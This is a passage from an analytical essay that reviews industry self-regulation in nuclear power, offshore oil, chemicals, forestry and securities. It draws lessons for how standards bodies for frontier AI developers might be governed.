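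Statistical work that Taylor and Wolak cite found that the risk of an unplanned outage had been falling at each plant before Three Mile Island and fell faster afterwards. The plants most at risk improved most. One would expect this if INPO was helping the weakest plants catch up, although those plants also had the most room to improve.

The progress has become harder to sustain. The NRC report shows that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO wants to halve the number of serious events from its 2021 level by 2030 but admits that this is proving difficult.

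Many things besides INPO helped nuclear plants improve. A research institute that the utilities had already founded developed common safety guidelines and better inspection methods. Experienced companies took over plants from smaller ones, and the number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012. Some states began to reward utilities for keeping reactors running, and operators learned from experience. The average plant produced less than half its potential in the early 1970s, and part of the rise from that level came before INPO existed.

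Above all, the NRC changed its oversight after the accident, and only the NRC could order a plant to close. In 2012 it had about 4,000 employees and a budget of $1 billion, roughly ten times what INPO spends now. A utility that ignored INPO's advice therefore risked both embarrassment and a later NRC order over the problems INPO had found.

Nobody can cleanly separate these causes, because every American nuclear utility joined INPO and researchers have no similar plants outside it for comparison. Taylor and Wolak call INPO a major factor in the improvement, which is plausible given how closely it watched each plant. The evidence does not show that INPO could have achieved this without the NRC. A presidential commission that later recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling faced the same difficulty.

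### The case for secrecy and the case against it

INPO does not publish its grades or plant reports. At first it sent the reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of these early reports and found them too tactful, because the chief executives who oversaw INPO were nervous about blunt written criticism. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and a later chief executive of INPO said discussions became more candid.

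Candour matters most among ordinary employees, who may have to describe their own mistakes or their manager's. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, asked the NRC to release safety reports that INPO had given it in confidence. The agency refused and the group sued. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled seven to four that the NRC could keep the reports secret. It held that the government may withhold commercial information that someone gives it voluntarily and would not normally publish. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, according to the Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Lets Critical Mass Stand* (1993).

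The NRC could have used its power over the utilities to demand the reports. A lower court had thought it better for INPO to provide them voluntarily, because people forced to report might be slower and less frank.

This secrecy keeps people who live near a plant from learning that its own industry rates it poorly. Researchers cannot check whether low grades predict accidents, so much of the evidence for INPO's success comes from INPO. After Davis-Besse, outsiders could not easily tell whether the evaluators had missed the warning signs or had seen them and failed to press the owner.

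The secrecy has limits. NRC staff may observe some INPO visits if the utility agrees, and the agency uses operating data that INPO collects. If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule and the utility does not report it, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out. The NRC also inspects plants itself and publishes the results, so the public does not depend on INPO to learn about a dangerous plant. Secret grades for AI models would be harder to defend if no public inspector could examine the same models.

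INPO's experience also complicates the argument that a body that receives confidential reports should not punish anyone. INPO hears about companies' mistakes and also gives them grades that can raise their insurance costs. It can do both partly because it delivers bad news in private, and partly because utilities could not hide all their problems from NRC inspectors anyway.

### What happened when plants began to compete

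One weakness of the comparison with AI is that most utilities did not compete for customers when they founded INPO. Each was usually the only supplier in its area, and state regulators let it charge customers enough to cover its reasonable costs, including spending on safety. It also lost nothing by teaching another utility how to run a reactor. An AI developer that delays a model or shares a useful method may lose business to a competitor.

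From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half the country's reactors to independent companies whose revenue depended on market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared safety changes at the sold reactors with those at reactors that stayed with regulated utilities over the same years. This removes trends common to both groups.

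Hausman found that safety at the sold plants did not get worse and may have improved. They had fewer unplanned shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation, although such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The plants also produced much more electricity. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners took better care of their plants because a reactor is cheap to run once built, so each day of a forced shutdown loses a lot of money.

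The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The safest reading is that competition did no visible harm, though many people had feared it would.

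That result may not extend to rare catastrophes, whose risk nobody can directly measure. A plant with fewer small failures may still be vulnerable to a large one. Hausman also warns that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs, and that her explanation depends on a strict regulator that can shut down an unsafe reactor. All the plants in the study, sold or not, stayed in INPO and under the NRC, so the study does not show how competing companies would behave without those two bodies.

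High prices can also tempt an owner to take risks. Taylor and Wolak note that wholesale power usually cost $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour but reached $3,000 in Texas in the summer of 2011, while running a reactor cost about $15 per megawatt-hour. At $55, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $40,000 an hour above its running costs, and at $3,000 it earns nearly $3 million. An owner who would normally shut down the reactor to check a doubtful valve might wait until prices fell.

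Competition in AI resembles that price spike more than the ordinary electricity market. Reactor owners all sell the same product and gain little by using a new design a month before anyone else. A developer that releases a more capable model first can win customers and investors, so the reward for skipping a safety test is largest when the test matters most. INPO survived the arrival of competition, which is encouraging, but by then its members had worked together for nearly 20 years and had agreed not to use its information for commercial advantage and not to share data on power markets.

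It is not yet clear whether INPO can attract new companies that lack that history. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers, though several others said they might join later. Most new developers have never built a reactor, so they have not seen the savings that established utilities credit to INPO, and some regard INPO as more red tape.

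Meanwhile, the government is doing less of its own checking. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, has defended a plan to inspect plants less often by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and he described INPO's reviews as far more intrusive than the agency's. But INPO is voluntary, and newcomers are waiting to see what the government does before they commit. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, a start-up, said it was too early to follow INPO's framework fully because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

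## Offshore oil: a safety centre kept inside the trade association

The American Petroleum Institute (API) handles both safety and lobbying for American oil companies, whereas the safety institute run by the country's nuclear utilities stays out of lobbying. Founded in 1919, API is the oil industry's main lobby in Washington. It has also written technical standards since 1924, when it published one for the threads on drill pipe. Nieves-Zárate (2023), in *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents*, counts nearly 700 API standards.

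Many of these standards have the force of law, because a regulator can require companies to follow a named API standard instead of writing its own rule. In April 2011 the federal offshore rules cited 80 of them, as API's standards director told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of David Miller* (2011). The Minerals Management Service, the offshore regulator before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, was poorly equipped to judge the standards it adopted. Weaver (2014), in *Offshore Safety in the Wake of the Macondo Disaster*, cites engineers who doubted its expertise. Government inspectors found records of follow-up visits for only 50 of the 2,298 violations the agency had cited in 2009.

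Volunteers, who numbered about 4,800 in 2011, write API's standards. They don't have to work for an API member, and some come from government and universities. A standard passes if a majority of everyone eligible to vote and two-thirds of those who do vote support it. On a committee of 30 where everybody votes, 11 people whose companies would find a requirement expensive can therefore block it. API says its standards reflect current industry practice, but the staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill pointed out in *Continuous Improvement Is Essential* that current practice is not necessarily the best.

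Turning private standards into law also raises a legal objection. *Interior Dept Gives Rules Drafted by Oil Industry Force of Law*, by the Project On Government Oversight, cites an administrative law scholar who said that federal reliance on a standard API controls could be illegal, because people can't comment properly on a proposed rule without access to the standard it adopts. In 2010 API decided to put its safety standards online for free, which answers the objection for any standard posted in time for comment.

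### The Deepwater Horizon commission

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 86 days. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the final report by the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, concluded that the American Petroleum Institute's (API's) lobbying had compromised its work on drilling safety standards. API regularly fought rules that regulators thought would make drilling safer, because those rules might cost its members money.

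Industry officials told the commission that API's proposed standards increasingly fell short of best practice. One called them the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. These witnesses had little reason to exaggerate, though the chapter doesn't say which standards were too weak.

The history of one rule is better evidence. In 1991 the regulator began drafting a requirement that every offshore operator have a safety management system, a written plan for finding and controlling hazards at each stage from design to maintenance. According to Nieves-Zárate, API asked the regulator to wait while API wrote its own standard. The regulator agreed, and in 1993 API published a voluntary guide, Recommended Practice 75. When the regulator tried again in 2006 and 2009, API argued that the industry had an admirable safety record, that voluntary programmes could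 better suit each company, and that a detailed written plan would not guarantee better performance. The government made the systems compulsory only in October 2010, after the blowout and almost two decades after Britain had adopted a similar approach. It based the rule on Recommended Practice 75.

In this case, API's role in writing standards helped its lobbying. Because it could offer to write a standard, it had a respectable reason to ask for delay, and the voluntary standard then became an argument against a compulsory one.

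The commission also noted that federal rules had no meaningful requirements for testing the cement that seals a well, or for the pressure test that shows whether the seal is holding. From 2004 to 2009, it added, offshore workers in US waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. These facts show that the American system was weak, but not how much of that was API's fault, since a stronger regulator could have written its own cement rule.

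The commission wanted the industry to set up a safety institute separate from API, modelled on the nuclear industry's INPO. Oil companies would still pay for the institute and lend it experts, but its own staff would lead audits of each company's safety practices. Companies might have to report their scores to their boards and insurers. Since the offshore oil belongs to the public, the government could make membership a condition of drilling. The commission expected the institute to be harder to set up than INPO had been, because oil companies varied more in size and technology, guarded their designs from one another, and worried that cooperation would bring antitrust claims.

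### API's answer

API rejected the criticism on the day the report came out. Van Ryan (2011), in *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*, quotes API's head of exploration and production policy, Erik Milito, who said the commission had cast doubt on an entire industry "based on its review of a single incident". The commission's complaint about API rested mostly on 20 years of lobbying, though Milito had a point about generalising from one accident. Van Ryan also pointed out that government regulations referred to 80 of API's standards. The commission had treated this reliance as a danger, because any weakness in API's standards passed into federal law.

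API was already developing a safety programme for deepwater drilling, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. In March 2011, API's board approved the Center for Offshore Safety after reviewing five existing programmes, including INPO. The centre would promote good safety management and rely on outside auditors, but API kept it within its own organisation.

API's president, Jack Gerard, thought the centre could safely sit within API because its "separately-funded standards and certification arm" would run the centre, and two outside accreditation bodies regularly audited that arm (Offshore, 2011). On this view, separate budgets and procedures within one organisation can protect standard-setting from lobbying as well as a separate organisation can.

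Keeping the centre inside API had practical advantages. API already had the committees and the experts, and by the end of 2012 the centre had published audit guides and begun a programme to accredit auditors. Elmer "Bud" Danenberger, an offshore safety consultant who later criticised the arrangement, called the decision encouraging in *API to establish offshore safety center* (2011), a post on his blog, Bud's Offshore Energy. He welcomed the link to API's standards staff but warned that the organisational details would be critical.

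### How high the walls were

The outside audits check API's procedures, but a committee can follow every procedure and still agree on a weak standard. ANSI, which accredits API as a standards developer, requires openness, a balance of interests and a fair hearing for objections. Under its rules, no single interest should dominate, but "no test for dominance is required".

Separate funding also does little if the same people do both the technical work and the lobbying. Less than three weeks after API's board approved the centre, API's standards director, David Miller, described the standards programme to the House subcommittee. In the same testimony he complained about delays in drilling permits and blamed them and the temporary drilling ban for lost oil production. He also objected that a new rule had changed 14,000 instances of "should" in API's standards to "must", which he argued made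 some requirements contradictory and potentially unsafe. This may well have been true, since the committees had written those provisions as advice, but a congressman listening to him could not have told whether he was speaking as an engineer or as a lobbyist.

A lobby that writes a safety standard can use it as a ceiling on what the government demands, though engineers may also have good reasons to think an extra requirement useless. In a September presentation to the regulator, API (2017) and other industry groups listed their "major concerns" about a federal rule on well control. One concern was that the rule's requirements for blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, went beyond API's own Standard 53.

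The centre's governance is its clearest weakness. Its board has up to 24 members, who represent oil producers, drilling contractors, service companies and industry associations. Workers have no seats. According to Nieves-Zárate, API approves the centre's board members, charter and annual plans, and reviews everything it produces for its members or the public. The centre must therefore show any report that embarrasses the industry to the industry's lobby before publishing it. No evidence has emerged that API ever suppressed a report, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it.

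The centre's purpose was also a little mixed, combining safety with resource development. When the board named Charlie Williams the centre's first executive director, he said the aim was to "develop America's vast resources in the safest manner possible" (API, *Center for Offshore Safety names Charlie Williams, Executive Director*, 2012).

A standards arm inside the Frontier Model Forum could have its own budget and an accredited procedure, the same assurances API offered. These assurances would be worth more at the Forum than at API because the Forum does not lobby, but much less if the Forum's board could still approve the arm's directors and review its drafts.

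### From volunteer adviser to official gatekeeper

The centre, which does not inspect rigs, gets its influence from the audits that the 2010 rule required of every operator's safety management system. At first operators could use their own employees as auditors. The audits varied so much in method and scope that the new regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), could not tell whether many of the systems worked.

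In 2013 BSEE required outside auditors and ruled that an approved body must accredit them. It also wrote three of the centre's audit standards into its rules. It approved the centre as the accrediting body in 2015 and, as of 2023, had approved no other. So API wrote the core of the standard, and its centre decided who could audit companies against it. Operators chose their auditors from the accredited firms, of which there were five in March 2021. The rules describe these firms as independent but don't specify how independent they must be of the operators that hire them.

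Nieves-Zárate concludes that the disaster left API with more influence, since it now supervised compliance as well as making rules. She attributes this to API's expertise and money, which a short-staffed regulator needed. That seems right, and it suggests that the safety centre stayed inside API, behind internal walls, partly because no other organisation was ready to do the work. The commission had told the government to rely less on API but had not provided another organisation that could accredit auditors in 2013.

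BSEE kept strong formal powers. It can reject an operator's plan to correct problems, visit a rig without relying on the auditor, order an extra audit or halt operations. It has mostly used these powers when paperwork was late. In November 2013 it cited 12 operators for failing to complete their audits or submit the documents, and it told five of them to stop work. Nieves-Zárate found little public information on whether BSEE had ever penalised an operator for having a bad safety system. BSEE also published no annual reports after 2017, and it did not post the results of the audits completed in 2017 and 2019 on its website until 2020.

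The centre deserves some credit, because auditors' reports became more consistent and detailed, which finally let BSEE compare operators. In the third round, which covered 52 safety systems, every operator had a written system. But more than 60% of the deficiencies were in the same five areas that had caused trouble in the previous round, including hazard analysis and equipment maintenance. Half of all deficiencies arose because operators did not carry out their own policies and procedures. API was right in 2009 that a written plan does not guarantee performance, but this is also true of voluntary plans.

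The auditors also worked from a checklist that covered every element of a system, although BSEE wanted them to concentrate on the most dangerous operations. Nobody has shown whether operators with better audits have fewer accidents. BSEE said in 2017 that it would look into this, and in 2023 Nieves-Zárate described the work as still pending.

### The National Academies ask again

In May 2016 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, repeated the commission's advice. Its report, *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations Requires Collective* (2016), called for a safety organisation with no advocacy role and suggested that the centre could become one if it left API. Every company working offshore would have to join. The committee included a retired Chevron executive and a former DuPont employee as well as academics, so the advice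 came partly from people who had worked in industry.

The National Academies' summary booklet, *Beyond Compliance*, praised the centre's contribution to safety but objected that people see API as an advocate for its members and therefore doubt that a body attached to it will identify those members' weaknesses. Wheat's group had made much the same argument about accountants in 1972.

Low membership was the other problem. In 2016 about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors worked in the Gulf. The centre had 14 operators, six drilling contractors and 10 service or equipment companies. The National Academies suggested that the annual fee, or the duty to undergo audits and share the data, might be keeping others out. By March 2021 membership had fallen to 18, of which 11 were operators, although API required its own members with offshore operations to join.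 (Nieves-Zárate gives the 2016 total as 20, which is what one gets by leaving out the service companies, so the real fall may have been from 30.)

Williams answered in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016). He said that the centre had already adopted several of the recommendations and that its members accounted for a significant share of offshore spending and working hours. He wanted every company to join ("We'd love for everybody to be a member"), but said non-members benefited too, because the centre's audit tools were free and essentially every audit had used them. This was a reasonable defence of the centre's usefulness, but in the published interview Williams did not address the proposal to leave API.

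Membership also provides more than the free tools. A non-member can download an audit guide without telling the centre about its accidents.

### The missing deaths

The centre collects members' accident data in confidence and publishes yearly summaries. The public has sometimes learned more from these than from the government. For its 2019 report, the centre analysed 47 audits from members and non-members, using BSEE records with the companies' names removed. BSEE had not published its own analysis of that round of audits at the time.

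Danenberger, who served on the National Academies committee, has checked the latest of these reports against official records. On Bud's Offshore Energy, he credits the centre with strengthening companies' safety systems and spreading good practice, but he thinks its data fall well short of what is needed to judge the industry. The centre has few members, but they did 78% of offshore oil and gas work in 2024, measured by hours. Still, important companies are missing. Only two drilling contractors belong, and Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, is not one of them. None of the contractors that run production platforms belongs, nor does the operator with by far the most safety violations in 2024.

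The centre's figures for 2020 to 2024 include three of the 12 work-related deaths offshore. Danenberger traces six of the nine missing deaths to non-members' facilities, including four in a helicopter crash on a platform in 2022. One happened during work for a member, and he doesn't say who was responsible for the other two. So members, for the most part, do not seem to have hidden deaths, but a voluntary scheme can still report an excellent year when most of the deaths happened at companies that never joined.

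He proposes an independent data collector with no ties to a lobby, compulsory reporting, checks on what companies submit, and public naming of companies in serious cases. Naming companies might make them less candid about near misses, but a death is hard to conceal and there is less reason to keep it confidential.

Government figures also have problems. BSEE is now part of a merged agency, the MMA, which acknowledges in its *2020-2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026) that earlier tables mixed operators' reports with other official records and often did not make clear which was which.

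### The Chemical Safety Board closes the file

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, had been among the sharper critics. In 2016 it warned that the audit scheme could "devolve into ineffective industry self-regulation" if BSEE did not assess the audits itself, and it questioned the centre's ties to API.

The CSB had also made three recommendations to API. In one, from 2014, it asked for a new standard on the equipment, procedures and people that a rig depends on to prevent a major accident. The standard was to include mandatory requirements and independent checks, and to aim to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. On 18 June 2025 the CSB's three members voted unanimously to close this recommendation as an "acceptable alternative action", meaning that API had met most of its aims by other means. In *Board Action Report*, Messer (2025)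 credits the fourth edition of Recommended Practice 75 and adds that the centre's work on offshore safety "cannot be understated" (presumably meaning "overstated").

Nieves-Zárate had judged the same edition, published in 2019, less favourably. She found that it still lacked a goal for reducing risk, a focus on major hazards and adequate measures of performance. The CSB applied a looser test, asking only whether API had met a majority of the objectives. American regulators adopt a particular edition of a standard, and when Nieves-Zárate wrote, the federal rule still cited the third edition, from 2004, so operators had no legal duty to follow the improvements that the CSB later praised.

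On the same day and in the same way, the CSB closed a recommendation to BSEE on independent verification, according to its *Board Action Report* (2025). Neither decision endorses internal walls between API's safety work and its lobbying. The recommendation to API concerned the content of a standard, so the CSB could accept the text without deciding whether a lobby should have written it. The centre has stayed inside API, and companies outside API can still drill without joining the centre.

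## Chemicals and forestry: one code kept in the trade association, one moved out

American chemical manufacturers kept their safety code inside their trade association, as the oil companies did with their safety centre. Paper and timber companies also started their code inside their trade association but moved it out in 2007. There is better evidence on the chemical code because federal law makes chemical plants report what they release, and outsiders could use the reports to compare members with non-members.

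### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

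The code has ten principles and more than 100 management practices, grouped into six sets. The practices cover areas including pollution prevention, emergency preparation and checks on how distributors handle chemicals. They require actions but set no level of performance. One practice requires "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Frontier AI developers have similar freedom under their own safety policies.

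For most of the 1990s, nobody outside a company had to check its claims. According to Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, and at first only the consultant who added up the results knew how each company had done. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it said it had never done so. One of its directors called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish one another.

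From 1996 the association gave the names of laggards to a committee of its board. Directors and staff urged these companies to do more, and some of the companies reportedly resigned. Members could also volunteer for a review of their management systems, and by July 2000 about half had done so. A review confirmed that a company had, say, a plan for spills during transport, but not that the plan worked. The company then decided who could read the results.

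In a simpler check, campaigners at the Public Interest Research Group called 192 member plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group tried again in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

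### Did the code reduce pollution?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the code began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The yearly gap in improvement was small, about 0.045 of a standard deviation. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, before and after it joined or left. But few companies joined or left, so this stricter test had little data.

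A more convincing finding from King and Lenox is that after the code began, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but the code does not seem to have made its members improve faster. King and Lenox suggest it may have done more to improve non-members, by directing public pressure at them. They also allow that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier.

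The members' poor starting position fits the theory of adverse selection, in which the worst performers have the most to gain from joining. If outsiders can't see how a company runs its plants, a badge without checks makes careless and careful companies look alike, which helps the careless ones most. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because the original members already belonged to the association when it adopted the code and so had not joined for the badge. Companies that joined later were dirtier than those that stayed out, but so were companies that left. Dirty companies may have joined just because they had more use for a chemical lobby.

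Adverse selection also makes it hard to measure the code's effect. If members pollute more, the code may have failed, or it may have attracted companies that would have polluted more anyway. The code can also look more effective than it was if the companies keenest to join were already planning to clean up.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. Comparing plants like the Louisiana one with similar non-member plants shows the effect of membership, as long as the pressure in New Jersey does not affect Louisiana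 in some other way, such as by leading Dow to move its dirtiest work there.

The 2013 version of the study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so that increase would cancel nearly four years of progress. The earlier version used a smaller sample and measured pollution relative to a plant's workforce. It found an increase of 7–9% in several tests and no clear change in others. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

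Membership could make pollution worse by relieving the pressure on companies to improve. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members received fewer planned government inspections, and possibly more lenient ones. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the code began. So companies benefited from membership even though outsiders could learn little from it about their emissions. A weak AI standard could do similar damage if officials tested a developer's models less often because it was a member.

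### Accidents and outside audits

The code seems to have worked better against accidents, at least in its early years. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. Matching members with similar non-members lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The benefit may have faded, since Li and colleagues found no significant reduction between 1995 and 2010.

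Self-interest could explain why the code did more about accidents than about pollution. An explosion wrecks a company's own plant and may kill its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Companies therefore had reason to follow good safety advice even without the threat of expulsion. An AI developer likewise has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying a model, but weaker ones to prevent harms that fall mostly on strangers.

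In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to complete a first round by the end of 2007. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King has mentioned a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme "achieve its promise".

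Later evidence is less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared how emissions changed after 2005 at member and non-member plants. It used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

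Certification may have had a modest benefit that these results missed, since accidents are rare and a small effect would be hard to detect. But it might have done little, because the auditors checked whether companies had the right management systems. The code still set no limit on pollution, so even a strict auditor could not fail a plant for how much it polluted.

### The Sustainable Forestry Initiative

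The American Forest & Paper Association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994, also to repair a bad reputation. Its members accounted for 90% of the country's industrial timberland, according to AF&PA's *Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) Program* (1999). In industry-commissioned polls, about 55% of people thought the industry did not practise sustainable forestry. The association required its members to follow a code on matters such as replanting and wildlife habitat, but it did not require outside audits. By late 1996 the association was under attack for this and losing members, as BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Loses Members Over Sustainable Forestry* (1996) reported.

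SFI also had a rival in the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which environmental groups had helped to found. The FSC required independent audits and put its own label on wood products. The forestry association had at first argued that a company's commitment should be enough, but this position was hard to defend when buyers could choose a label backed by audits. *Sustainable Forest Industry*, a letter defending SFI that BuildingGreen published, described SFI's goal as becoming "the recognized standard for sustainable forestry in the U.S."

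The association gave up control in stages. In 2000 a new non-profit, the Sustainable Forestry Board, took charge of the standard. Sampson reports in *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program* that conservation groups, academic or professional experts, and industry leaders each held a third of the board's seats. Sampson, who later sat on SFI's external review panel, adds that outside auditors had certified more than 34 million of the programme's 45.7 million hectares by 2002. In July 2006 the association and the board approved a full split, which took effect on 1 January 2007.

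The split changed the board's powers more than its membership. *Forest Certification Update* (Fernholz, Howe and Bowyer, 2007) describes a board of 15, with five seats each for forest companies, environmental non-profits and other forestry interests, which was close to the existing balance. But the trade magazine TTJ reported that the board now ran the whole programme, including the label, marketing and promotion. The forestry association could no longer use the label to promote its members while another body wrote the rules behind it. The new organisation still had a mixed purpose of its own, because it both wrote the standard and advertised it.

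Most of the new requirements came before the split. The board had rewritten the standard for 2005 to 2009 after inviting public comment. In December 2005 an international umbrella group for forest labels endorsed SFI, on condition that it set up a system for accrediting auditors. In 2006 SFI issued rules for tracing certified wood from the forest to the shop.

It is less clear who funded the programme after it became independent. SFI's *Program Progress Report 2006* celebrates that independence but does not identify the funders. The participants it lists are mostly timber and paper companies, with some state agencies, universities and conservation groups. If those companies' fees supplied most of the income, SFI was legally independent but still relied on the industry for money.

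Critics said that timber companies still steered the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), and the campaign group ForestEthics called it greenwash. SourceWatch's *Sustainable Forestry Initiative* lists the chief executives of Weyerhaeuser, Plum Creek, West Fraser and Smurfit-Stone among the board's industry directors. All four companies took part in SFI, so their chief executives helped govern a standard that auditors applied to their own businesses. The American accounting profession had ruled this out in 1973 by requiring its rule-writers to leave their employers.

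Still, on a board of 15 that decides by simple majority, five company directors need three allies to pass or defeat a proposal. How easily they could find them depends on who holds the other seats. One director from outside the industry's part of the board ran the woodworkers' department of a trade union, whose members also depend on logging.

### Competing labels and demanding customers

A rival label can make a standard stricter, because buyers want proof, or weaker, because forest owners choose which standard to adopt and may leave one that asks too much of them. SFI needed audits and tracing to satisfy customers such as the British government, which checked the programme against its own criteria for legal and sustainable timber. SFI's external review panel described keeping up enrolment as a challenge after large changes in land ownership. Certified land grew from 135 million acres in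 the 2006 report to more than 175 million by 2011, according to ANSI's *SFI Issues Open Letter on Value of Forest Conservation Programs* (2011). That growth could mean buyers trusted the label or owners found it easy to earn. AI developers that could choose among several standards bodies would put the same pressure on them as forest owners put on SFI.

Chemical companies faced a competing standard too. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their main suppliers to get certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The chemical association tried to persuade them that Responsible Care was at least equivalent, but Ford insisted on an independent audit. The association later let members combine the two certifications. So both industries accepted outside auditors while customers were asking for them. Separation from the trade association cannot explain the audits,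 because the chemical code never left its association and auditors had certified most of the land in the forestry programme years before the split.

Chemical distributors, which buy from manufacturers and resell, show how strict a trade association can be when its members have something to lose. According to Nash, their association ended three memberships in 1995 because the companies refused to have an outside firm check their policies, and later ended nine more because companies refused on-site audits. Many members wanted a common audit because Responsible Care required manufacturers to inspect their distributors, and each manufacturer did this in its own way. A distributor that could not satisfy the manufacturers risked losing its supplies. Large customers could put similar pressure on AI developers by refusing to buy from any without a certificate, whoever ran the standards body.

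There is little evidence on whether separation improved the content of the forestry standard. SFI's 2006 report quotes a Texas Forest Service study finding that loggers followed recommended practices significantly more often when delivering to an SFI mill. The study dates from September 2005, more than a year before the split, so any benefit it found arose while the programme still belonged to the association. To isolate the effect of separation, researchers would need to compare certified and uncertified forests before and after 2007, and allow for the FSC and the new auditing rules. King and Lenox warned that even a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. They could do it for chemicals because the government, rather than the trade association, collected the figures.

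## Securities: separating the brokers' regulator from the market it ran

A chemical company that found its association's code too demanding could resign and go on making chemicals, but an American brokerage firm normally has to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) to deal with the public. FINRA is a private organisation that can fine a firm or put it out of business. It grew out of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which for 35 years owned a stock market and also policed the dealers who traded on it.

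### Self-regulation under a government agency

In the 1930s many American shares traded "over the counter", through dealers across the country rather than on an exchange. The *Maloney Act* (1938) let these dealers regulate themselves through an association registered with the SEC. The association needed enough members, spread widely enough, to do this. The NASD followed in 1939 and became the only such association for securities dealers.

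Membership was optional at first. For a time the SEC supervised the dealers who stayed out, but this proved expensive and ineffective, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. In 1983 Congress made nearly all of them join. Under *15 USC 78o*, a broker's registration with the SEC takes effect only when the broker joins a registered association, or an exchange if it trades only there.

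Since 1975 the SEC has had to approve a self-regulator's rules before they take effect, and it can write rules for the self-regulator. A law passed that year also gave the SEC milder ways to punish a self-regulator that neglects its duties. Before then the SEC could do little except cancel the body's registration, which was so drastic that the SEC rarely acted. It used the new penalties four times between 1980 and 1992, once fining a clearing company $2 million.

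Firms face a similar series of escalating penalties. FINRA, like the NASD before it, investigates a member, brings charges before a panel and can impose a fine, a suspension or expulsion. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court of appeals.

### The missing eighths

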